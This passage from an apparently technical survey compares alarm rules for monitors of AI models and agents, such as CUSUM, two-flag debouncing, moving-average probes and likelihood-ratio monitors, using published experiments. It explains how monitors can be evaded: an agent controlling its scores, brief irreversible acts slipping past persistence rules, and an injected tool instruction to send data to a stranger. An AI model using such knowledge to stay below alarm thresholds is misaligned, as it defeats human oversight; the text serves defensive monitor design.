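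Control over the scores matters more. In the theory of covert changes, the adversary chooses the average of the harmful scores, but random variation eventually triggers an alarm. An attacker who dictates a sensor's readings can remove that variation, so the monitor may never raise an alarm. The total can then grow by up to the allowance at every look for as long as the attack continues, and neither √γ nor γ limits it.

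Urbina and colleagues found that an attacker who falsifies a sensor knows exactly what readings the monitor will receive, while one who manipulates a pump or generator has to predict how the physical system will respond. That response also depends on things like consumers' demand for electricity, so the second attacker runs a real risk of detection and will probably have to act more cautiously.

An AI agent may fall between the two. It produces the text or actions that the monitor scores, but it may be unable to predict the scores that a separate model will assign. Unless the designer can show that the agent can't predict them, the cap of h + aT is the safer guarantee. Even this cap limits harm only if the scores reflect what the agent does. Urbina and colleagues note that an attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can make all readings look normal while driving the plant into an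 unsafe state. A monitor that scores only an agent's own account of its work has the same weakness.

Dependence between looks also raises the limit. Suppose nine tenths of each score's deviation from the average carries over to the next look, which is plausible for token scores. The noise in a long sum is then about 4.4 times as large as with independent looks. If the designer keeps γ at 10,000, the largest total for a CUSUM tuned to the signal's strength rises from 77 to roughly 335.

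Ramtin and colleagues also end their calculation at the first alarm, which assumes that the alarm stops the harm. When a signal is so weak that alarms are barely more frequent than chance, a reviewer may find nothing unusual in the flagged looks and let the agent continue. The harm would then resume, and the total could reach several times the limit.

### Harm that accumulates and harm done at once

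The square-root law also assumes that weaker signals do less harm. The 2026 paper sets the damage per look proportional to D^ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1, and the largest total damage is then of order γ^(1−ρ). For bell-curve scores, D is proportional to μ², so ρ = 1/2 means that damage is proportional to the signal's strength, and the largest total grows as the square root of γ. If damage falls more slowly as the signal weakens, with ρ = 1/4, a hundredfold increase in γ multiplies the largest total by about 32 instead of 10. As ρ approaches 0, the total grows almost in proportion to γ.

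At ρ = 0, harm does not depend on the signal. An agent could do full damage at every look while its scores stayed normal, and only a chance alarm would stop it. A designer therefore has to measure how much harm is possible at each score before using any of these limits.

For harm that accumulates, such a measurement limits how much harm an agent can do without raising an alarm. Suppose an agent is copying customer records, and tests show that each look's score starts at zero and rises by at least 0.01 for every record copied during that look. If a CUSUM with h = 5 and a = 0.5 stays silent for 100 looks, the agent must have copied fewer than 5,500 records. If that limit is too high, the designer can adjust the settings.

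No such calculation works for deleting a database's only backup, because the agent needs just one look to do it and the limit applies to the total over 100 looks. The CUSUM guarantees only that a look without an alarm scored below 5.5, and a deletion that scores 5 still destroys the whole backup. The theory of covert changes doesn't cover this case either, because it describes signals that become weaker as γ grows.

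The power-grid simulations of Urbina and colleagues show how an attack's final and largest effects can differ in a single system. With one type of controller, an attack on a generator had to shrink to zero to stay undetected, so the grid's frequency returned to normal and the attack had no lasting effect. But the temporary deviation could still be large, and a sudden change of more than 0.5 hertz can damage generators beyond repair. A monitor that would look excellent if rated by the final deviation might not if rated by the largest one.

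For an irreversible act, the designer needs a guarantee that the monitor can catch it in a single observation. Every harmful version of the act must score above the level at which one observation triggers an alarm, and the monitor must be able to block the act before it takes effect. Debouncing can't guarantee this at any threshold because it waits for repeated high scores before raising an alarm.

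## Experiments on guardrails that score text token by token

Persistence requirements suit streaming guards because a harmful chatbot answer usually runs over many tokens, so a guard that reacts a few tokens late can still withhold most of it. Developers have added persistence through the rule that turns flags into alarms, an average over recent scores, the guard's training, or a memory that feeds into each new score. Few published tests change only one of these at a time.

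### Qwen3Guard's two-token rule

The streaming guard in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* labels each token safe, controversial or unsafe. It counts both "controversial" and "unsafe" as flags and raises an alarm only after two flags in a row. The Qwen Team added this debouncing to keep detection stable and prevent spurious flags.

The drawback of requiring a second flag depends on how the team trained the guard. They had labels for whole answers, but a streaming guard needs a label for every token. So they had several language models continue each harmful answer from each of its tokens. They looked for the first token at which at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a judge model also classified the text so far as unsafe. That token and every later one received the answer's harmful label.

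In this training data, harm never stops once it has begun. A guard that has learned this should keep flagging after its first correct flag, so waiting for a second flag delays detection by about one token. But the guard may also keep flagging after a mistaken first flag. False flags would then cluster, and the two-token rule would remove few of them.

To measure detection delay, the team had annotators mark the first sentence of each answer that became unsafe or controversial, and dropped answers with inconsistent annotations. On the remaining 813 answers, the guard's first alarm fell within the marked sentence almost 86% of the time. On another 569 samples that also contained the model's reasoning, which is less structured than a finished answer, the guard detected unsafe content within 128 tokens in about 66.8% of cases. Most sentences are much longer than two tokens, so a sentence-level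 test can hardly detect the delay that debouncing adds.

The team also compared the streaming guard with a Qwen3Guard model that reads finished answers. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful answers caught. On the same benchmarks of English answers, the largest finished-answer model averaged 83.9 and the largest streaming model averaged 81.1. The streaming version sees only part of the text, has a different output layer and debounces, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these differences. The team reports no test without debouncing, so it is unclear how many false alarms it prevents and how many harmful answers it causes the guard to miss.

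### Averaging over sixteen tokens

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, average scores instead of counting consecutive flags. Their monitor for Anthropic's Claude models includes a linear probe, a small classifier that takes a weighted sum of internal activations the model already computes. After each token, the probe gives the log-odds that the exchange is harmful. During training, they average these log-odds over the last 16 tokens, because otherwise one token with a spuriously high activation could cause the whole exchange to be classified as harmful. In use, they replace the 16-token mean with an exponential moving average (EMA), which stores only one number between tokens. They did not try training with an EMA.

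They also changed the training loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Their labels apply to whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange can open with a long harmless stretch, so an ordinary loss would penalise the probe for scoring that stretch as harmless. The new loss gives most of the weight to the positions with the highest averaged scores. It barely penalises the probe for scoring a harmless opening as harmless, but heavily penalises it for confidently scoring any part of a harmless exchange as harmful. This matches how a streaming guard works, since one such false alarm would block the rest of the answer.

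To separate the effects of the two changes, Cunningham and colleagues trained probes with both, with each one alone and with neither. They set each probe's threshold to refuse 0.1% of exchanges in WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, so that no probe could do better simply by raising more alarms. They tested the probes on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, people who try to break a system's safeguards so that its developer can fix them. The probe with neither change missed the most attacks, each change helped, and the probe with both missed the fewest, about 1.4%.

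In another test, performance improved as the training window grew to about 16 tokens, then declined. This fits the theory of bursts, in which the best window length depends on how long the harm lasts, so 16 tokens may not suit other kinds of harm.

The harmful passages in this test were probably long. An answer counted as a successful attack only if it earned at least half as many points on a checklist of details as an unguarded model's answer, so an answer with only one dangerous detail would usually have counted as harmless. The test also counted an attack as stopped if the probe raised an alarm at any point in the answer, even near the end. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this may understate the success of attacks. The 1.4% therefore doesn't account for short disclosures or late alarms.

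It is also unclear how much we can learn about alarm rules from the comparison. The unsmoothed probes were trained differently, but the test setup seems to have applied an EMA to every probe's scores. If so, the experiment shows that averaging improves training, but not how a probe would perform if a single high score could stop the answer.

The probe and the separate language-model classifiers were matched on false-alarm rate for ordinary chats, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The complete system, in which a second classifier checks what the probe flags, refused 0.05% of production traffic, and red-teamers found one serious vulnerability in it in about 198,000 attempts. These are strong results for the whole design, but it differs from earlier versions in too many ways to tell what the smoothing contributed.

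### False alarms from a few suspicious words

Scientists discussing a pathogen use many of the same words as someone planning to misuse it. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that probes trained like the one above still depend too much on these shared words. The training loss gives the most weight to the highest-scoring stretch of text, and a few technical terms can be enough to make a stretch score highly. In one of their examples, a novelist asks whether "Neo-Ebola" is a believable name for a fictional disease, and the older probe classifies the request as harmful. The older probe has this problem even though its training data already contained a substantial amount of harmless science.

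Their remedy keeps the 16-token averages but changes the input to the training loss. For each exchange, it averages the eight highest window means into one prediction. They describe this as requiring several windows to support a harmful verdict. A second term penalises uneven scores among the suspicious windows, but only in harmless exchanges.

The requirement is weaker than it sounds because the windows overlap. A new 16-token window ends at every token, so each token in the middle of a text belongs to 16 windows. Suppose every token scores −4 except one that scores +12. All 16 windows containing that token have a mean of −3, so the average of the top eight is also −3, the same as the highest window alone. If the surrounding scores are level, the two measures also match for any run of up to nine high-scoring tokens, because at least eight windows contain the whole run. Averaging the top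 eight windows instead of using only the highest therefore does not directly protect against false alarms from an isolated technical term. The improvement that He and colleagues measured probably comes from how the new loss changes what the probe learns.

On biology, at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless test exchanges, the new probe's detection rate was 35.55% higher than that of strong streaming baselines. He and colleagues don't say whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points, but it is probably in percentage points. They also report a 16.80% gain in a summary score that averages detection over false-alarm rates from 0.1 to 10%, with extra weight on the low rates. That gain is the difference between 65.35 and 82.15 on Meta's Llama 3.1. The eight-window loss alone raised the score to 78.83, and the penalty on uneven scores added the rest.

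The gains support their diagnosis, since the older probe had the most trouble where vocabulary could not separate harmful from harmless conversations. With Alibaba's Qwen3 as the monitored model, the new probe led the older one by 7 points where the main difficulty was telling attacks from random harmless chats. Their published averages imply a lead of about 32 points on a set in which harmful and harmless conversations were both about biology.

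Applying the smoothness penalty to harmful exchanges as well made detection worse. On chemistry with Qwen3, the summary score fell from 76.22 to 74.69, although for some other models the difference was within the variation between training runs. He and colleagues explain that evidence of harm may appear in separate parts of an exchange, such as an early request and a much later elaboration. Training with the penalty on these exchanges can therefore weaken a probe's response to intermittent evidence.

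In use, the probe runs an EMA over the scores instead of counting windows. He and colleagues tested four weights for the newest score while leaving the trained probes unchanged. Detection was best at 0.1 and declined at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, for both the new probe and the older one, in biology and in chemistry. This is the clearest evidence for a slow alarm rule, since nothing else changed. Because 0.1 was the slowest setting tested, an even slower one might do better on the same data. Their formula applies the EMA to scores that are already 16-token means. With the numbers from the earlier example of inertia, this double smoothing would delay the alarm from the fifth harmful token to the fourteenth.

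A persistence requirement also can't filter out a false signal that lasts. The new probe still raised false alarms on long professional conversations full of technical terms, and on players asking for advice about a game in which they spread a virus. Such conversations can keep the scores high for hundreds of tokens, far longer than the span of any of these averages.

### Long inputs and the highest-scoring window

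A monitor that averages over a whole text has the opposite problem. If a 1,000-token attack raises each of its scores by 10 in an input of 900,000 tokens, the overall mean rises by only about 0.01. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) tests several ways of avoiding this in probes that detect requests to Google's Gemini model for help with cyberattacks. The selected probe takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages as the score for the whole input, so surrounding harmless text does not dilute an attack's score.

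The next table compares this scoring rule with others. The long inputs contained large amounts of program code, and the harmful ones also included an attack request. The harmless security questions were short and superficially resembled attacks. Where the table mentions highest single tokens, each scoring part of the probe uses its own highest-scoring token, and the probe adds up the results.

| Scoring rule | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Disguised attacks missed |
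|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the whole input | 99.13% | 0.5% | 11.41% | 47.56% |
| Highest EMA, weight 0.5 | 1.73% | 13.55% | 16.78% | 14.15% |
| Highest ten-token mean | 3.03% | 1.23% | 6.71% | 42.46% |
| Trained on ten-token means, used with highest single tokens | 1.73% | 1.85% | 12.75% | 22.97% |
| Trained and used with highest single tokens | 0.4% | 7.76% | 4.70% | 44.78% |

The whole-input mean is unsuitable for long inputs. The ten-token mean missed few attacks in them and flagged only 1.23% of the harmless ones, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens. If false alarms were equally likely at any token, this would be roughly one false alarm per 70 million tokens.

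It is harder to tell whether the averaging itself caused the improvement. The probes in the third and fourth rows share a design and training method, but differ in whether the final score comes from ten-token means or single tokens. Using means roughly halved the false alarms on harmless security questions but nearly doubled the share of disguised attacks missed. Over all the test sets, the weighted error was 2.64% with means and 2.50% with single tokens, results that Kramár and colleagues could not distinguish statistically. With twice as many scoring parts in the probe, means had the lower weighted error, 2.74% against 4.50%, mainly because single tokens caused many more false alarms on long inputs.

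For each row in the table, Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted error on validation data, rather than fixing the false-alarm rate. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a miss, while a false alarm on the harmless security questions counted less than a miss. They also trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. This is a sensible way to choose a probe for deployment, but a row with fewer misses may therefore just have a more sensitive threshold.

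The second row is a poor test of moving averages in general. Its EMA gives half the weight to the newest token, so one very high score can still raise an alarm almost by itself. Kramár et al. also trained the probe on whole-input means and added the EMA only after training. He et al. found that a weight of 0.5 was clearly worse than 0.1, although they tested different models and a different kind of harm.

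The Gemini experiments score complete user inputs, so they measure whether a rule catches a brief attack in a long text, but not how soon. They do not test whether a probe could stop an answer partway through. They also keep the attack unchanged while the harmless text around it grows.

### Guards with a learned memory

A guard can also learn what to remember from earlier tokens. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes the Iris Cyber Probe, which uses a small recurrent network to update a memory after every token. The probe takes activations from Beam, a Reflection AI model, and each score reflects both the current token and the conversation so far. A single score above the threshold triggers an alarm, so unlike debouncing, this method sets no minimum number of suspicious scores, though the probe may in effect learn one.

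The probe's training labels also differ from Qwen3Guard's. A language model divided each recorded agent session into separate requests, actions and explanations, and labelled each one. If the model in the session refuses a harmful request, the request is labelled harmful and the refusal is not. The probe therefore learns to lower its score when the harm ends, while Qwen3Guard's labels stay harmful to the end of the answer. This matters for intermittent signals, because a guard that never lowers its score can't show whether harm has resumed.

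Alfano and colleagues set the thresholds on validation data so that the probe flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions. On the test data, it flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions and detected 93.1% of harmful chunks. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read the text, detected 72.7% at a threshold chosen the same way. This gap does not measure the value of memory, because the probe was trained on over a million labelled chunks and K3 had no special training for this task.

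A better comparison is with a similar probe that sees only the current token's activations. With 10,000 training chunks, the two performed about equally. With more data, the probe with memory became better at locating harmful chunks. Its advantage was much smaller elsewhere:

- On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe with memory flagged 0.56% and the memoryless one 0.65%, a difference well within the statistical uncertainty.
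- On isolated requests, where there is no earlier conversation to remember, a summary of detection at false-alarm rates up to 10% came to 0.867 with memory and 0.866 without.

Both tests took their thresholds from the same validation data as before, so the harmless coding sessions again show how much the false-alarm rate depends on the traffic. The same setting flagged 5.44% of one harmless collection and 0.56% of another.

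The probe's design also allows smoothing, in which the guard averages its scores over the last K tokens. Alfano and colleagues' main experiments compare kinds of memory, not values of K. They report that detection declines as the text before a chunk gets longer, but they caution that the content of the sessions changes too.

Alibaba's *PGuard* (2026) also compares guardrails with and without memory, using the same underlying model in each comparison. One version scores each token from its current activations alone. Another adds several moving averages of earlier activations, some fast and some slow, and learns how much weight to give each. A third uses a recurrent network. The table gives the average F1 score (from 0 to 1) on eight sets of model answers.

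| Underlying model | No memory | Moving averages | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.815 | 0.858 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.795 | 0.833 | 0.860 |

Memory helped in all four cases, though neither type of memory was consistently better. The developers calibrated thresholds separately for each version, so the false-alarm rates were not exactly equal, but on everyday traffic every version flagged between 2.3 and 2.8% of harmless answers. The versions with memory are therefore unlikely to have scored higher just by raising more alarms.

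The result reversed for questions about cyberattacks and about biological, chemical and similar dangers. With Qwen3.5-9B, the memoryless version averaged 0.833, the recurrent one 0.789 and the moving-average one 0.773. These tests score user queries instead of answers, and a single question may contain little information for a memory to use. That would be consistent with the Iris tests on isolated requests, but *PGuard* does not test this explanation.

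Versions with memory also reacted early, raising their first flag within the first 10% of the text in 86.3% of the harmful answers they detected. This figure excludes the answers they missed. Answers in safety benchmarks are also often harmful almost from the start, which gives a slow rule plenty of time to react.

### The length of the harmful passage

The best-controlled comparisons favour smoothing. Cunningham and colleagues found that it reduced successful attacks at a fixed refusal rate, and He and colleagues found that slower moving averages detected more. The Gemini results are mixed, and a learned memory improved only some tasks. Designers have good reason to expect smoothing to help on text like these test sets, especially when harmful answers are long and most false flags are brief.

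None of these studies varied the length of the harmful passage while holding everything else fixed. He et al. come closest, though not by design. Their biology and chemistry exchanges averaged about 3,000 tokens, and a set of general high-stakes conversations averaged about 300. Their probe's advantage over the older one shrank to about one point or less on the shorter set. But that set also had looser definitions of what to flag, and a conversation's length doesn't show how long its harmful passage is. Kramár et al. varied the total length of the input, and Alfano et al. varied the length of the text before each chunk.

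The chunks in the Iris tests separate harm from its surroundings, but many are long. The test set has about 257 million tokens and 126,000 labelled chunks, so the average chunk could be as long as 2,000 tokens. A chunk counts as detected if any of its tokens crosses the threshold. A detection rate of 93.1% for such chunks doesn't imply the same rate for a password or a one-line command, which may be shorter than 16 tokens.

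The tests also provide little evidence about opponents who adapt to the persistence rule. He and colleagues describe their evaluation as largely static. With the Iris probe, 0.56% of recorded attack attempts succeeded unflagged, down from 8.27% without it, but the attacking system had received no feedback from the probe. The red-teamers at Anthropic attacked live systems and could learn from refusals, so their results are more informative about determined opponents. However, each reported campaign tested one complete system with a fixed design, and none included a version that differed only in its smoothing.

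Much of the missing evidence would be easy to collect. Alfano and colleagues already know where each chunk begins and ends, so they could report detection by chunk length without running the probe again. The Qwen Team has released its guard and the sentence-labelled answers it used to measure delay. An evaluator could run the guard on those answers with and without the second-flag requirement, adjust the thresholds so that both versions flag the same share of harmless answers, and compare how often each version misses harmful passages of different lengths.

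## Experiments and incident reports on monitors of agents' steps

A monitor can check a long chatbot answer hundreds of times, but an AI agent that books travel or repairs software may finish in ten or twenty steps, and a monitor usually checks each tool call or turn only once. Waiting for a second flag therefore takes up much of the run, and the agent may make a payment or delete a file in the meantime. Most experiments with such monitors study agents that fail at their tasks, since failures are common and easy to label. These experiments show how quickly evidence builds up over a run, but an agent that does harm may leave different evidence.

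### A likelihood ratio for the whole run

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) monitors agents, some of which use tools, as they solve maths problems or answer questions. After each step, a second model called a verifier rates how likely the run is to end in a correct answer. The monitor uses these ratings to raise alarms while the run is still going. A false alarm is one that stops a run that would have succeeded.

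Even perfectly accurate ratings don't by themselves provide a good alarm threshold. Suppose the verifier gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the rest a 50% chance, and both figures are right. A designer who wants at most 1% false alarms might stop every run rated below 1%. That would stop about half of the runs that were going to succeed, because low-rated runs seldom succeed but are so common that they account for about half of all successes.

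E-valuator instead uses a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the ratings so far in failing runs divided by their probability in successful runs. The ratio starts at 1, and the monitor raises an alarm when it reaches 1/α, where α is the false-alarm probability the designer accepts. For α = 5%, the threshold is 20. The ratio is the gambler's stake behind Lorden's formula, but with a single bet placed at the start of the run, so in a successful run it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Statisticians call this bound Ville's inequality and a stake that satisfies it an e-process. The bound covers the whole run, however long, whereas γ is only an average time between false alarms.

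Unlike CUSUM, the ratio has no floor, so a run of unflagged looks can delay a later alarm, as it does with a moving average. For the monitor that flags 1% of normal looks and 80% of harmful ones, with independent looks, a flag multiplies the ratio by 80 and an unflagged look multiplies it by about 0.2. A flag on the first look raises an alarm at once. After five unflagged looks, the ratio is down to 0.0003, and an alarm takes three flags in a row.

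The calculation assumes that failing runs look bad from the first step. If a failing run instead has a 10% chance of turning bad at each step, the ratio falls only to about 0.6 over those five steps, and two flags are enough. E-valuator can learn such patterns because it estimates the ratio from the whole sequence of ratings, with a separate classifier for each step.

But an estimated ratio may grow on average even in successful runs, and then the bound no longer holds. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore also set a threshold from data. They run the monitor on held-out successful runs, record the highest ratio in each, and choose a threshold that, with high confidence, at most a share α of new successful runs will exceed. The table gives their results for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, with a false-alarm limit of 40%. The theoretical threshold in the table is a variant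 that is easier to reach at the final step.

| Alarm rule | False alarms | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's rating below 40% | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, theoretical threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, measured threshold | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier's rating, measured threshold | 12% | 36% |

Of the rules that stayed within the false-alarm limit, E-valuator (third row) caught the most failing runs. It took 3.2 steps on average to stop a failing run, compared with 4.3 for the rule in the last row. But that rule raised less than a third of the false alarms it was allowed, so this does not compare their speed at the same false-alarm rate. A 40% limit is also far too loose for most safety monitors. Sadhuka and colleagues leave unsafe runs to future work.

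### One threshold or accumulated evidence

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) examined whether the ratio used by E-valuator justifies its added complexity. Their own monitor raises an alarm the first time a score crosses a fixed threshold, set using labelled runs. They compared it with two versions of E-valuator, one with the theoretical threshold and one with the measured threshold. All three rules received the same scores and calibration data.

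One task was to catch wrong solutions to maths problems from Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and from a Mistral model, which solved 26%. The other was to catch harmful output, both in red-teamers' conversations with a chatbot and in single answers scored token by token. All the rules stayed within their false-alarm limits except E-valuator with the theoretical threshold, which exceeded the 5% and 10% limits on the Mistral solutions.

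E-valuator with the measured threshold had detection rates close to those of the fixed threshold with an equally strict guarantee. The two caught similar shares of wrong solutions on the maths problems, while E-valuator caught more in the red-team conversations and the fixed threshold caught more among the single answers. On the maths problems, they differed mainly in timing, with the fixed threshold raising its alarms about halfway through a solution and E-valuator much later.

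This seems to contradict Sadhuka and colleagues' finding, though differences in how delay is measured may partly explain why. Schirmer and colleagues average the delay only over the bad runs that a rule catches, so a rule that catches some extra runs near the end looks slower. The verifiers also differ. Both studies use scores that rate everything up to the current step, so each score already includes some accumulated evidence, and accumulating the scores adds less when the verifier is good.

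The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of rule. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier with the Mistral model's own confidence in its tokens, detection at a 30% false-alarm limit fell from over 90% to about 50% with every rule. They also set the threshold to limit the share of bad runs missed, accepting whatever false-alarm rate followed. That guarantee is attractive for a safety monitor, but it covers only bad runs like those in the calibration set, so it may not hold if the agent adapts.

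*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also tests memory. It trains a small recurrent network to predict from an agent's steps whether the run will fail, and raises an alarm the first time the network's score crosses a threshold. Compared with a version that pools the steps without keeping their order, the recurrent version ranked risky moments better on two of four benchmarks and worse on the other two, with differences of at most 2.5 percentage points. At a nominal 10% false-alarm limit, the full monitor caught 56 to 93% of failing runs across the benchmarks, with roughly 15 to 39% of the run still to go. Two older methods would rank near the top on detection rate alone, because they caught more than 80% of failing runs on three of the benchmarks, but they did so only just before the runs ended.

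### CUSUM on agent logs

The monitor in Dubey (2026), *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, uses no verifier. It reads an agent's log, which records the text of each step, how uncertain the model was about its tokens, and details of the tool calls. A small network trained only on healthy runs predicts the next step's measurements, and the score is the size of the prediction error. Page's running total then adds up the scores above an allowance. The monitor keeps separate totals for text, uncertainty and tool calls so that a change in one is not hidden by the others, and it raises an alarm when the largest total reaches a threshold. Dubey uses healthy runs to set the threshold so that only a chosen share of them would raise an alarm.

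On simulated logs, the monitor caught 71% of failures, on average 4.6 steps before they happened, with a false-alarm rate of 4.4%. The simulator generates the measurements directly, without a language model, so these figures describe the method under favourable conditions, and Dubey bases no claims about deployment on them.

The other tests used real agents with failures that Dubey injected at a known step. Here the main comparison was with a memoryless monitor that measures how far each step lies from normal ones. Over 1,002 runs, the advantage of the CUSUM monitor depended on how many steps remained after the failure began:

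- With three steps or fewer, it detected 9 percentage points more failures.
- With four to eight steps, it detected 14 points more.
- With nine or more, it detected 40 points more.

The first monitor also has the predicting network, so the difference between the two can't all be attributed to CUSUM's running total. Still, the pattern is what the theory of bursts predicts. The same pattern also explained a puzzling result with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The monitor caught 38% of failures in the Gemini runs and 57% in comparable runs by a Qwen model, but the Gemini runs typically ended four steps after the failure began and the Qwen runs eight. Among failures with similar time left before the run ended, the rates were 53% for Gemini and 56% for Qwen.

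Detection also depended on the type of failure. The monitor caught between 48 and 100% of loops, depending on the set of runs, but at most 20% of cases in which the agent received the wrong document. No monitor based on prediction errors detected slow drift away from the goal. Control charts that monitor prediction errors have the same weakness, and CUSUM did not fix it here.

When Dubey calibrated the monitor on one model's runs and applied it to another's on matched tasks, it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on the second model, it separated healthy from failing runs well. For anyone who updates the underlying model often, the need to recalibrate may be a bigger problem than any detection delay, since each update could require a new set of healthy runs.

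Some failures can be detected without statistics. Dubey also wrote fixed checks, one of which recomputes a stated total from the tool results the agent received. On one set of runs, the CUSUM monitor caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms on 11 of 63 healthy runs, while the checks caught 60% and raised no false alarms. Another check tests whether a tool's result has a form that the tool can return. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs, and 215 of its 218 detections came within one step of the failure. An alarm this reliable doesn't need confirmation from a second look, but the check covers only two of the injected kinds of failure and catches fewer than half of those failures.

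### How few steps carry the evidence

Dubey's injected failures lasted as long as the test design allowed, so Dubey also ran the monitor on AFTraj-2K, other researchers' collection of agent runs, which includes 771 failures. The run ended within three steps of the first error in 61% of these failures, and at least nine steps were left in only 7%. With a 5% false-alarm limit, the CUSUM monitor caught 4.8% of all failures. It caught half of those with at least nine steps left, compared with 17% for the memoryless monitor. Neither monitor caught any failures with three steps or fewer left.

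These are the most direct measurements of duration in this literature, and they count against slow rules. To catch most of these failures, a monitor that requires three flags in a row would have to flag every available step. But the memoryless monitor failed on them too, so dropping the persistence requirement would not have helped without better scores.

Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, studied completed failures in customer-service dialogues, persuasion attempts and agent tasks. They had three language models rate how relevant each turn was to the failure. Depending on the dataset, 4.7 to 11.3% of turns received a high rating, or one or two turns in a run of 20. The first of these came, on average, 59 to 84% of the way through the run. The models had access to each run's outcome, which may have made late turns look more important than they seemed at the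 time.

Their monitor suits this kind of evidence because it estimates how much each turn contributes to a failure and keeps the few largest contributions so far, wherever in the run they occurred. A suspicious turn therefore still counts ten turns later, whereas debouncing would have discarded it after one normal turn. On the customer-support dialogues, the monitor's best accuracy was 81.3%, compared with 69.5% for a model that only predicts the outcome from the text so far. On the persuasion and agent tasks, the gain was two or three percentage points.

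A monitor can also try to intervene before the harmful step. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) gives the example of a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes with the stove on. No single step is dangerous, but the risk grows while the agent is away. ProbGuard sorts situations into a few states, estimates from past runs how often each leads to another, and intervenes when the probability of staying safe falls too low. In driving simulations, it gave up to 15.84 seconds of warning at a setting that produced no false alarms. With household agents, one setting cut unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the completed tasks, while a stricter one cut unsafe behaviour by 94% but left fewer tasks completed.

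This is a single-look rule, since one dangerous state is enough to trigger an intervention. It might protect against irreversible acts better than any rule that waits for flags, but somebody has to define the unsafe states in advance. It also uses past runs to predict future ones, and an agent that knows about the monitor may behave differently than in those past runs.

### Gao's audit of alarm thresholds

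All of these monitors need a threshold, and there are far fewer runs than tokens to set it with. Gao's audit, the source of some of the earlier false-alarm figures, shows that a threshold can work very badly even when the probe has an excellent AUROC. AUROC, the usual measure of a probe, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

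In the relevant test, an agent built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reads a tool result that contains an injected instruction, such as an order to send data to a stranger. The monitor runs once, before the agent's next action, and predicts whether the agent will carry out the instruction. Gao gave the agent ten attempts at each case and used 100 separate cases that contained safe attempts to set thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 5 or 10% of cases. A case counts as a false alarm if any safe attempt raises an alarm, and as caught if any harmful attempt does, so a case with both kinds of attempt is included in both the false-alarm and detection rates.

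| Monitor | AUROC | 5% setting: caught | 5% setting: false alarms | 10% setting: caught | 10% setting: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible text only | 0.786 | 2 of 38 | 2 of 75 | 22 of 38 | 15 of 75 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.803 | 2 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 20 of 38 | 14 of 75 |
| Text and last-token probe | 0.799 | 1 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 22 of 38 | 15 of 75 |
| Probe on the average over all tokens | 0.922 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 4 of 38 | 0 of 75 |

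The probe with by far the highest AUROC caught nothing at the 5% setting. One reason is that its AUROC is somewhat inflated, since it compares single attempts while the other three compare whole cases. The larger reason is that AUROC averages over every possible threshold, while an alarm uses only one. At the 5% setting, the threshold was the second-highest score among the 100 calibration cases, where each case's score was the highest among its safe attempts. Two safe cases with unusually high scores can push such a threshold above every harmful score, even if harmful attempts nearly always score higher than safe ones.

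With only 38 harmful cases, detecting none is still compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%. Gao had planned for at least 40 cases and labels the test's support insufficient. The results cover one small model and one kind of attack, and Gao does not conclude that probes fail in general. On two other tasks, monitors that combined a probe with the text caught 64% and 72% of positive cases at the 5% setting.

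At the 10% setting, the error was in the other direction, with the first three monitors producing the false-alarm rates of 18.7 and 20.0% mentioned earlier. If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the last-token probe would have had only a 0.17% chance of raising 14 or more false alarms. The test cases must have differed from the calibration cases in some way that affected the scores.

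The most cautious finite threshold is the highest score among the m normal cases used for calibration. It is too low if all m cases score below the level that 5% of new cases exceed, which has probability 0.95ᵐ. For 95% confidence this probability must be at most 0.05, which is why a 5% limit requires at least 59 cases. A 10% limit requires 29 cases, a 1% limit 299 and a 0.1% limit 2,995. E-valuator's measured threshold has the same kind of minimum. Schirmer and colleagues also use a weaker guarantee that holds only on average over possible calibration sets, for which 19 cases are enough at 5%.

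### Tuning a persistence rule on whole runs

The same method works for persistence rules if the designer calibrates the complete rule rather than the individual flag. For a rule that requires two flags in a row, the designer takes the lower score in each neighbouring pair and then the highest of these values over the run. The rule raises an alarm exactly when that highest value exceeds the threshold. A run that scores 0.2, 0.9, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7 has a value of 0.6 under this rule and 0.9 under a single-look rule. For a k-of-n rule, the designer takes the k-th highest score in each window and then the highest of these values, and for CUSUM the highest total. Each normal run then contributes one number to the calibration, however many steps it has.

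This removes a problem with the calculations for counting rules. If false flags cluster, the recorded runs already contain the clusters, so the threshold accounts for them without a model of how looks depend on each other. Only the runs have to be independent. The designer can also compare rules fairly by setting each one to the same false-alarm rate per run and counting the harmful runs it catches.

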